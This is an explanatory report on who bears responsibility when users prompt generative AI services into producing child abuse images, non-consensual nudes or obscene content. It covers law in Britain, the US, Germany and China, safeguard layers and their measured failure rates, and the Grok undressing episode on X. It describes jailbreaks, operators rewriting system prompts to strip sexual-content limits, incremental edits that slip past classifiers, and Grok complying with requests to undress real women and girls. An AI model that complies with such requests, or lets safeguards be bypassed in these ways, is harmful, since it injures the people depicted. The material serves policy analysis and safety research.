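# Provider responsibility for prohibited content that users prompt generative AI platforms to produce

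## Who and what is involved when a user prompts a model into making prohibited content?

A generative AI service is a website, app or programming interface that lets people use a trained model to generate text, images, audio or video. Whoever offers the service is its provider. Users direct the model with a prompt, which is typed text, sometimes with a photograph attached. Most prompts are harmless, but some ask for sexual pictures of a real person or of a child, or for other material that the law or the service's own rules forbid. The service sometimes produces this material, which is then prohibited output. Courts, legislators and regulators in several countries are now working out how to divide responsibility between the user who asked for the material and the provider whose system made it.

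### One request from start to finish

Suppose a man saves a colleague's portrait from her social media page, uploads it to an image service and asks for a version without clothes. What happens next depends largely on choices other people made months earlier. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence for abuse images of children that also fits this case. Somebody develops a model and publishes it, either as a download or as a hosted service. A user then accesses the model and makes a request, the model generates the picture, and somebody may store, share or sell it.

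Development matters because a model's abilities come from its training data. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recounts that DeepNude, a 2019 "undressing" app, could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women. The paper adds that researchers have found pornography and known child abuse images in large general-purpose datasets such as LAION-5B.

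When the man presses "send", the provider combines his words with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026, *Terms of (Ab)Use*). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes the checks that follow. Classifiers (models that sort a prompt or an output into allowed and not allowed) first assess the request and can stop it before it reaches the image model. A second model inspects the uploaded photograph, and later the finished picture, before the user sees anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, which covers a later version, also describes layered protection and warns that, without safeguards, the new model's realism could allow more convincing sexual deepfakes of real people.

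If no check stops the picture, it appears on the man's screen. The service may keep a copy, and he may save the picture, send it to friends or post it. Some services generate and post a picture in a single step. In December 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted sexualised pictures of women and girls directly in comment threads on the social network X. The colleague takes no part in any of this and may never learn of it.

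### The parties

| Party | Part in the request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Chooses the training data, trains the model, decides how to release it | The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download |
| Adapter | Trains an existing model further for a narrower purpose | People who publish variants that imitate one real person |
| App operator | Runs the website or app, writes the system prompt, sets the checks | A "nudifier" site |
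| Social network | Shows the result to others | X |
| User | Writes the prompt, supplies the photograph | The man in the example |
| Person depicted | Has only a likeness in the picture | The colleague |

Companies that never handle the image are also involved. Ding and colleagues count 11 categories of technology behind such images, including app stores, search engines, cloud hosts and payment firms. They cite an audit of 85 nudifier websites in which Amazon and Cloudflare supplied hosting or content delivery to 62, and Google supplied the log-in for 53. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), guidance from a child safety organisation, has a shorter list: AI developer, AI provider, data hosting platform, social platform and search engine.

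One company can fill several of these roles. "Grok" is the name of both a family of models and the chatbot that gives access to them, and the chatbot posts its pictures on X. In other cases, different parties fill the roles. The operators of Alien Chat, a Chinese companion app, attached their own system prompts to a foreign company's language model. Nudifier sites generally do not disclose which model they run, so an outsider cannot trace the developer. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's servers, and a user who does this is also the operator.

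Character.AI involves another party, because its users write characters for other users to talk to. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an additional layer of authorship. Some character writers put disclaimers in the opening message to signal that they do not fully control what the character will say.

### Plain requests, steering and jailbreaks

The simplest way to get prohibited output is to ask for it. Ding and colleagues quote prompts to Grok such as "put a bikini on her" and "take her clothes off". These prompts take no skill to write, and their purpose is obvious to anyone who reads them.

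Steering is slower, with the conversation moving in small steps until the model produces something it would have refused if the user had asked for it directly. The model's replies can also move the conversation this way. Kieserman and colleagues read 2,078 Reddit posts from communities that discuss Character.AI and found people annoyed or distressed because characters had turned sexual unasked, even in role-play between parents and children. One user complimented a character once and received a marriage proposal. Far more of the complaints were about too little sexual content, and some users shared ways to get around the filters.

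Those methods are jailbreaks, meaning wording or settings that make a model ignore its safeguards. Pandit and colleagues read the terms of six services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek) and found that all but Google's explicitly ban jailbreaking. Operators can jailbreak a model as well. *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), a report in China's Legal Daily (法治日报), describes how a programmer named Zheng and five partners rewrote system prompts to bypass a model's built-in limits on sexual content, then charged users for chats and pictures. The defendants pointed out that users had picked the characters and typed the instructions. The court in Yuyao answered that users could do so only within a framework the defendants had built, and convicted all six. Nobody appealed, and the judgment is final.

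### Four classes of prohibited output

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal almost everywhere. It includes photorealistic pictures of the abuse of children who do not exist. British law covers such material however it was made, even if the child is wholly invented, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Countries differ on borderline cases. As Mojica-Hanke and colleagues read German law, a user who generates a cartoon-like image and does not mean to spread it commits no offence. The amount of AI-generated material is rising fast. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that assesses reports of CSAM, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) puts the increase at 26,385 per cent, which implies about 13 videos the year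 before.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person that someone made or shared without that person's consent. The undressed colleague is an example, and making such an image from her ordinary portrait is called nudification. The same image could be lawful if she had consented, but a classifier cannot determine from the image whether she did. A nude made from a schoolgirl's yearbook photograph is both NCII and CSAM.

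Obscene text and images involving only adults, real or invented, are illegal in some countries and ordinary products in others. The Yuyao service generated more than 370,000 still images at its users' request. Examiners classed more than 9,000 of a random sample of 12,500 stills as obscene, and the six operators went to prison for making obscene material for profit. Ding and colleagues note that AI companies elsewhere have begun adding "spicy" and "erotica" modes to their chatbots.

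The remaining class is output that only the provider's own rules forbid. An explicit love scene between two fictional adults is legal in much of the world, but Character.AI's filters may cut one off mid-reply. Kieserman and colleagues presume that the company wanted to make the service less sexual because many minors used it. The six sets of terms that Pandit and colleagues read ban misinformation and other harmful content alongside illegal content, and none of them explains what users may safely ask for.

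### Making, possessing and distributing

The man in the example can request the picture, have it made, keep it and send it on, and the law may treat each act differently. British law punishes making, possessing and distributing CSAM. The law on intimate images of adults is newer and less uniform. In *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), Ofcom, the British communications regulator, listed sharing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, as an offence, and noted that creating one or requesting its creation would become unlawful on 6 February 2026. It mentioned possession as an offence only for images of under-18s.

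British law now covers tools for making prohibited images as well as the images themselves. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) sets out the government's plan to ban nudification tools, and Parliament passed a ban in the Crime and Policing Act that April. The Act also makes it a crime to adapt, possess or supply a model optimised for making CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The government says this second offence will not criminalise AI developers whose models others misuse.

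US federal law focuses on distribution. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 prohibits publishing intimate images without consent and, since May 2026, has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a report. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws. Several make it a crime to create such an image but don't clearly define who the creator is, so it is unclear whether the term covers only the user who typed the request or also the company whose model produced the image. Five of the 63 explicitly address technology companies or their tools.

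A provider's legal position can change from one act to the next. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that, under German criminal law, the user is the main offender in making CSAM and the person responsible for the model is at most a helper. That person is not criminally liable for storing the result as long as they do not know about it and act without delay once they find out. If they sell user histories that they know contain CSAM, they could become a distributor in their own right. The distinction between making and distributing also matters in China. *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), a report in the Yangtze Evening Post (扬子晚报), quotes a defence lawyer as saying that on 3 December 2026 a Shanghai appeal court changed the Alien Chat convictions from making obscene material to making and distributing it, but left the prison terms unchanged.

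### Why generating differs from hosting

Much of internet law developed around hosting. A person uploads a file, a service stores and displays it, and the legal dispute is about what the service did once it knew about the file. Notice and takedown, the duty to remove specific content after being told of it, fits this model. So does hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known prohibited files.

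Scanning and takedown both need an existing file, and there is none until the user prompts the model to make it. British border officers can scan a phone for known abuse images in about 15 seconds, but the scan misses new images that aren't yet in the police database. Before Britain moved to permit controlled testing, developers could not lawfully check whether their models would make child sexual abuse material, and images could be taken down only after someone had created and shared them, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Child sexual abuse imagery produced by AI*.

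A provider that generates content can control the training data, the system prompt, the checks before and after generation, and the user's account. A developer who releases an open-weight model loses nearly all of these controls once someone downloads it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that social networks that build AI tools into their own apps set rules for what users enter, what the tools produce and how that content spreads, and that they accept more responsibility for these tools than for ordinary posts.

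Laws written for services that host content can fail to cover services that generate it. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 over the spread of Grok's images, but said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. Britain's Online Safety Act generally covered a chatbot's pictures only if they were pornographic, came from a search of the internet or could reach other users. That gap may close. When the Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April, MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported that chatbots were set to come under the rules on illegal content. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood expected ministers to make the change through secondary legislation.

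### Four kinds of responsibility

Calling a provider "responsible" can mean that the state may punish it, that an injured person may sue it, that a regulator may step in, or only that it deserves blame.

Criminal responsibility usually depends on what a person knew or intended. In Germany only individuals can be criminally responsible, so a prosecutor would pursue a company's legal representative rather than the company. Civil responsibility is between private parties and leads to damages or a court order. It covers contracts, including the terms that users accept when they sign up. Pandit and colleagues read six sets of terms, all of which make the user solely responsible for outputs and the provider liable for none. But those terms don't bind the colleague in the photograph, who never agreed to them, or a prosecutor. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that a clause forbidding CSAM gives no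 protection from criminal liability in Germany, and could even help prove that the provider foresaw the risk.

Regulatory responsibility means duties that an authority enforces against a company, typically with fines, whether or not a victim has sued. Moral responsibility doesn't depend on a statute, and even users of the same service disagree about it. The Character.AI users whom Kieserman and colleagues studied variously blamed the platform, the character's writer and the person chatting. Other users might tell that person that the bot's aggression was their own fault.

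The same request can make a user criminally liable without making the provider answerable to a regulator. From 6 February 2026, a person in Britain who asked the standalone Grok service for a nude image of a colleague was committing a crime, but Ofcom has said it had no power to investigate the service for making illegal images.

Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, describes the outputs of generative AI as "co-produced by design and user input". The user starts the process without composing the result, the developer builds the model without choosing that particular result, and the model is not a legal person. The older legal distinction between the author of content and the company that carries it therefore does not settle how much responsibility the provider bears, what kind of responsibility it is, or which company bears it when several helped provide the service.

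## How do providers block prohibited output, and how well does it work?

Providers combine several safeguards because none of them stops everything. Before anyone uses the model, the developer selects the training data and trains the model to refuse prohibited requests. The other safeguards act during a request or on the user's account afterwards. The man who uploaded his colleague's portrait would encounter them in roughly the order below.

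### Safeguards inside the model

A developer can leave material out of the training data so that the model never learns to depict it. Removing CSAM alone isn't enough, because image models combine things they have learned separately. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may merge the two. Thorn and its partner, the non-profit All Tech Is Human, therefore recommend removing children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tests how much protection this gives.

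Researchers tried more than 20 automated ways of finding children in captioned images. The best found 94 per cent of them, which would still leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions of images. The researchers then trained image models from scratch on filtered data and tried to make them produce a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in for CSAM used for legal and ethical reasons. They needed at most 12 prompts to get one with high probability. Filtering had some effect, since the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models, but anyone able to retrain the model could remove most of this effect. After further training on 1,000 pictures of children, a filtered model needed about as many prompts as an unfiltered one, and the age difference shrank to two years. Filtering also made the models worse at lawful uses, such as drawing playgrounds,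 or young women when the prompt was "mother".

Creţu and colleagues count prompts because a user can try again. If one prompt works with probability *r*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts works is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A prompt that works one time in five has about a 93 per cent chance of working at least once in 12 attempts.

Developers also train models to decline prohibited requests or answer them with something harmless. For example, the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, which reasons about a request before drawing, turns many hostile prompts into acceptable pictures. But refusal is a learned tendency that weakens when a conversation moves away from the training examples, and both jailbreaks and gradual steering exploit this weakness.

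The system prompt gives the model written instructions, such as to refuse nudity. A provider can change it in minutes without retraining the model, but a user's wording can sometimes override it. Its protection also depends on the operator's intentions, as the Yuyao defendants showed when they rewrote theirs to get more sexual content from the model.

### Checks on the words, the photograph and the result

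A prompt classifier fails when innocent wording produces prohibited output. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexualised images on X, found that much of the abuse involved incremental edits, each a small change to the previous picture. A classifier that reads one message at a time can allow every edit, and the study recommends safeguards that consider the whole conversation.

The man's request also includes a photograph, and the surest way for a provider to prevent nudification is to refuse to edit photographs of real people. OpenAI partly adopted this approach when it launched its video model Sora 2 in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the company restricted uploads of images showing a photorealistic person, restricted all video uploads, and set stricter thresholds for content involving minors. Refusing all edits to photographs of real people would also stop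 users from retouching their own holiday pictures, so most providers of image editors accept photographs and try to judge whether each requested edit is acceptable.

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested how well GPT, Gemini and two versions of the Chinese model Qwen recognise unsafe requests to edit images. GPT and Gemini refused more than four in five edits when the instruction itself was unsafe, but allowed over 75 per cent when the instruction was neutral and the picture was unsafe. The main exception was sexual pictures, where three of the four systems refused edits to unsafe images more often than edits to safe ones, by 40.7 to 57.8 percentage points. The Qwen version that the researchers ran on their own machines offered no protection. Gemini also refused 14.0 per cent of harmless edits to harmless pictures, and GPT refused 11.5 per cent. The colleague's portrait is an easier case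 for these systems because the photograph is harmless and the instruction reveals the intent.

Some researchers have tried to protect the photograph instead, by making tiny changes to its pixels that are meant to spoil any later edit. The person depicted would apply these changes before posting. Many nudification tools work by inpainting, in which the model repaints the body and leaves the face and background unchanged. *BODYBENCH* (2026), the first test of such protection against nudification, concluded that its success against the usual kinds of editing does not show that it works against nudification.

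A classifier that checks the finished image can catch prohibited content that the prompt's wording concealed, but how well this works depends heavily on which classifier the provider picks. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, settling some disagreements by discussion. The SD Safety Checker matched the agreed labels on 59.0 per cent of images, Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5 per cent and the Moderation API on 89.2 per cent.

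### Known files, ages and accounts

Hash matching works well for files that investigators have already seen. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, dominates this market, according to *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI compares files with fingerprints from its own child safety team and from Thorn's library, as it explains in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. Matching can catch a known abuse image that a user uploads for editing. It can also catch copies of a generated image after somebody has reported it, but not the original, because it isn't on any list yet.

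Providers need a classifier for new images, and François and colleagues count fewer than five on the market. Some developers train theirs on confirmed CSAM, with help from the few organizations allowed to hold it. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. This avoids handling illegal files but misses abuse in which the child's face is out of view or the nudity isn't explicit.

Age checks on users keep children out of adult modes. They do nothing about an adult who wants a picture of a colleague. Restricting a feature to paying customers has a similar limit. When xAI did this with Grok, Steffen Herbold, an AI engineering professor at Passau, doubted that it was a sufficient response while users could so easily get around the protections, according to the University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?*

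The last safeguard is action against the account. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced warnings in ChatGPT that interrupt people who look for abusive material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reported that the company also deletes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeat offenders face longer pauses, closure or a report to the authorities. These measures limit how many times a person can try, but they take effect only after at least one attempt, and a banned user can open another account or move to an open-weight model.

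### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI publishes failure rates for its image models. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), the company wrote prompts designed to produce prohibited images in every category it tracks, including violence and sex. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus determined the result. OpenAI then measured how many of the violating images each check would have blocked.

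| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Prompt check would stop | 77.2% of those | 47.8% of those |
| Image check would stop | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| At least one check would stop | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating pictures that both miss | 27 | 58 |

The two modes give users a forbidden picture at similar rates, in about 0.9 and 0.8 per cent of all attempts. In thinking mode the model makes far fewer forbidden pictures, but the checks miss a larger share of them, probably because the requests that still produce them are less obvious. A catch rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a service keeps forbidden pictures from users.

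The checks matter most for sexual requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports results by subject for two new models, Sunburst and Flare. With Sunburst, the checks blocked 89.1 per cent of sexual prompts, compared with 21.9 per cent of prompts overall. Of the sexual prompts, 10.4 per cent produced a safe image and 0.52 per cent produced a prohibited image that reached the user. That last figure was 1.04 per cent for Flare and 2.07 per cent for the previous version.

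The percentages fit a set of about 193 sexual prompts, of which one, two and four got through, so the apparent fourfold improvement rests on a difference of three prompts. OpenAI reports that none of the differences in forbidden pictures shown is statistically significant. The chance of success also grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.52 per cent chance, a user who made 100 of them would succeed at least once about 40 per cent of the time, unless the provider closed the account first.

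Both sets of prompts were OpenAI's own, and the company warns that they don't represent normal traffic. Neither card gives a separate result for requests to undress a real person in a photograph. The later one groups "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious satire and jailbreak attempts. The cards also omit how many harmless requests the same checks block, and on a popular service that number can be far larger than the others.

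### Ten million requests a day

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 0.1 per cent of them, or 10,000, ask for prohibited output. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore stops 9,500 prohibited requests and misses 500, but it also blocks 99,900 of the 9,990,000 lawful requests. About 9 per cent of its 109,400 blocks are correct.

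Most classifiers return a score rather than a simple yes or no. OpenAI's free moderation model, for instance, returns one for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). A developer can choose the score at which to block. The table shows what might happen if the provider in the example moved that threshold. The error rates are invented, but the direction of the change holds generally.

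| Threshold | Prohibited requests caught | Missed | Lawful requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser (catches 85%, wrongly blocks 0.1%) | 8,500 | 1,500 | 9,990 | 46% |
| As above (95%, 1%) | 9,500 | 500 | 99,900 | 9% |
| Stricter (99%, 5%) | 9,900 | 100 | 499,500 | 2% |

Moving from the middle setting to the stricter one stops 400 more prohibited requests but blocks 399,600 more lawful ones, or 999 lawful requests for each extra prohibited one. A provider may well accept that for CSAM, but it is harder to defend for swimwear or a medical drawing. The mix of users matters as much as the classifier. If 1 per cent of requests were prohibited instead of 0.1 per cent, about half of the blocks at the middle setting would be correct.

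A second check can improve this trade-off. Suppose a slower and better model re-examines only the 109,400 flagged requests, confirms 95 per cent of the correct flags and clears 90 per cent of the wrong ones. The service then blocks 9,025 prohibited requests and 9,990 lawful ones, so 47 per cent of its blocks are correct, and it misses 975 prohibited requests instead of the 1,500 missed at the looser threshold. In OpenAI's image checks, by contrast, either layer can block on its own, which catches more prohibited content but adds up the wrong blocks of both layers.

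The second model might read a written policy and reason about it, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does. A provider can change the policy without retraining the model. Dedicated classifiers trained on large, high-quality datasets can still do better on complex risks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

In November 2026 OpenAI released a new CSAM classifier, free to vetted organisations. The company estimated that, on pictures users had uploaded, it would flag 48 per cent fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, so a flag would be about twice as likely to be right. Newsroom America also gave results from early partners, though they measured different things. At fal, a company that hosts image models, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, one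 flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

The average hides a serious gap between racial groups. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the classifier caught 61.3 per cent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other groups. They praise OpenAI for publishing the figure, since other developers of such classifiers publish nothing comparable and may do better or worse. Seven months earlier, François and colleagues had called it an open secret that "no one can say how well those algorithms work".

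### Why testing for CSAM is legally risky

OpenAI could train and evaluate that classifier on past cases because the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of CSAM, gave it controlled access. Testing an image generator is harder because a tester who gets the model to produce CSAM has made an illegal image and now possesses it.

Britain's approach is to give authorised testers a legal defence if a test produces an illegal image. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, set out this defence as an addition to the Crime and Policing Bill. The bill already let ministers authorise tests for investigating CSAM image-generators, and the new clause widened this to extreme pornography and NCII. Ministers make regulations that authorise particular people to test, and the defence then applies to those people.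 The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely candidates.

Passing the Act did not by itself authorise anyone to test, so a developer without authorisation runs the same risk as before. The law firm DWF noted in July that only certain provisions had come into force on 29 June. In August the official online text of the Act still marked section 72, the offence covering CSAM image-generators in England and Wales, as "prospective" (not yet in force). It is unclear whether ministers had authorised any tester by December 2026.

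The United States has only a partial equivalent. Arkansas and some other states exempt adversarial testing from their CSAM possession laws, but those exemptions don't protect testers from stricter federal laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told the outlet that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while abusers don't. She wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor that would shield companies from prosecution for this kind of testing. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks state legislatures for a safe harbor for good-faith prevention work, but that would not remove the risk of federal prosecution.

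Until then, companies test indirectly. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from an industry group, advises testers to imitate real offenders as closely as the law permits. Testers can also use a stand-in for the prohibited content, as Creţu and colleagues did with glasses, but a model's failure rate on the stand-in may differ from its rate on the real material. François and colleagues suggest that a trusted body hold verified CSAM on a closed server, where developers could submit their detection models and get back only the scores. This would show which classifiers work, but not how easily an image generator produces new abuse images, because testing that would still require someone to make them.

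### The safety-by-design commitments

Much of what companies do about CSAM before release is based on a voluntary pledge that Thorn and All Tech Is Human organised in April 2024. Thorn (2025) lists 11 companies behind it: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. They promised to adopt principles for preventing AI-generated CSAM and to publish their progress. Companies not on that list have followed, including the video company Runway, which describes its safeguards as closely aligned with the principles (McDowell, 2026, *Our Approach to Child Safety*).

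The companies report on different schedules and in different formats. Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed to report every three months, according to Portnoff in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, while others chose to report once a year. Thorn's *Safety by Design Annual Progress Report* (2025) explains that companies could meet the commitment in two ways, and that some with public transparency reports used those. This saved them work but makes companies hard to compare. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) described "real wins" in the first year. A list of measures that companies have taken can support that claim, but it doesn't show how often their models still produce CSAM, and the legal barrier to testing makes that figure very hard to obtain.

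Creţu and colleagues tested one of the central recommendations, keeping depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in training data. They found that it gave limited protection for models that stay on the developer's servers and none for open-weight models. Senators Cornyn and Kim have proposed a US bill to encourage a more basic step, screening datasets for CSAM and reporting any that is found. Thorn has since written a further protocol with the UK's AI Security Institute and says it will work with standards bodies to make such measures "measurable and auditable".

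## What happened when Grok undressed people on request?

xAI was not among the 11 companies that Thorn listed behind the pledge. In late December 2025, users of X, which xAI owns, began asking Grok in large numbers to undress people in photographs. Grok often did so and posted the results in public, where researchers and reporters could count them. That makes this the best-documented episode of its kind.

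### The product before New Year

In 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode for adult content. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research group AI Forensics, dates the mode to August and notes that it allowed full nudity on Grok's own website. Critics objected at once. The US anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN published a warning titled *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*, and civil society groups predicted "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes" in a letter.

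Imagine was a separate product from the @Grok account on X, which produced the pictures that researchers later counted. On X, it mattered more that the company had put image editing inside a social network, where any posted photograph could be edited. A user could reply to a stranger's post with a sentence such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would answer in the same thread. The user didn't have to find a nudifier site, upload a file or pay. Lawfare explained that the woman in the photograph would get a notification for each picture, so generating an image and harassing her with it became one act. According to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General, a group of US attorneys general later asked xAI to let X users control whether Grok could edit their content. The request suggests that users lacked that control.

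There is less evidence about why the company allowed this. A single unnamed source told reporters that Musk "was really unhappy" at a meeting about restrictions on Imagine, according to KEYT, a local US news outlet. Around the same time, three members of xAI's small safety team publicly announced that they were leaving.

### The first days of January

Requests to undress people grew through December. On 28 December the Grok account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls aged about 12 to 16. A similar reply on 2 January admitted "lapses in safeguards". Such apologies were easy to mistake for company statements, but Tom's Guide pointed out that the chatbot itself had generated the 2 January reply.

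On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that date and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from it, about 14 times as many.

Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself in a red dress just before midnight that night. The next day she saw that strangers were asking Grok to strip her to a bikini. She assumed it would refuse, but it complied. When she protested on X, copycats asked for more explicit versions. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) reported her case and counted public requests over ten minutes on 2 January. Users made 102 attempts to put people in bikinis, mostly targeting young women.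 Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. Most requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes.

### Counting the pictures

AI Forensics published the first large study, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok and 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering for content. At least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. About 95 per cent were replies, nearly always to someone else's post. Google's Gemini model classified 53 per cent of the images as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and 81 per cent of those people as presenting as women. A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions.

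In Bouchaud's analysis, Gemini classified 2 per cent of the images, or about 400, as showing somebody aged 18 or younger. That group includes 18-year-old adults, and most of the people in it were not in minimal attire. Bouchaud checked the 400 by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15 per cent of the sample. Some images showed children who looked younger than five. Because Bouchaud checked only those 400 images, the review could correct cases where Gemini had underestimated someone's age, but not cases where it had classified a teenager as an adult.

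The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made in the 11 days beginning on 29 December. Using an AI tool, it classed 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children, according to figures reproduced by The Decoder. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images Grok made in that period, this gives about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,338 of children. Because the sample contained only 101 images classed as showing children, chance alone gives the second estimate a plausible range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for any misjudged ages.

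Conger and colleagues used a much larger sample of 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January. The reporters used one AI model to pick out the images containing women and another to judge whether those were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41 per cent of all the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Estimate | Average per hour |
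|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of sample | No total |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 3.0 million (65%) | About 11,400 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million (41%) | About 8,300 |
| Researcher cited by Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | No longer total | About 6,700 |

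Most of the gap between 1.8 and 3 million comes from what each team counted. CCDH included men and children, and its definition covered anyone in swimwear, even in an ordinary pose. The newspaper counted only women and chose a cautious estimate. CCDH's count also covered two extra days, but they added only about 200,000 images of any kind.

None of these totals measures how many people Grok undressed without their consent. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that CCDH did not examine the prompts, so its figure combines altered photographs of real people with images made from text alone. Ars Technica added, in *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, that some photographs may have been sexual before Grok edited them. But the counts also leave out images that users made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

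### Restrictions and retests

xAI was slow to treat this as a fault in its product. When Reuters asked about sexualised images of children, the company replied "Legacy Media Lies". On 3 January Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. He celebrated Grok's users and features in at least 30 posts on 7 and 8 January, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

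X first restricted image-making on 8 or 9 January (reports differ), when it limited the feature to paying users on the @Grok account. The number of images fell sharply. X argued that the limit would help it hold abusers accountable, but a spokesperson for the British prime minister complained that it turned making unlawful images into "a premium service". Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* reported that free users could still reach the image generator through the Grok tab on X and through Grok's own app and website.

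On 14 January X announced that the @Grok account would no longer let anyone, including subscribers, edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X also said it would stop users in countries where such images are illegal from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, both through the account and in the Grok tab (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The company then said it would extend the country block to the standalone app, according to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*.

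These measures worked best on the public @Grok account. AI Forensics found that the share of its images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. After that, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Much less had changed on the app and website, where journalists, including some in Britain, still obtained photorealistic nudes of real people the day after the announcement, according to a timeline by Futurism. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* recounts how a reporter for The Verge uploaded photographs of himself and found that Grok "readily undresses men".

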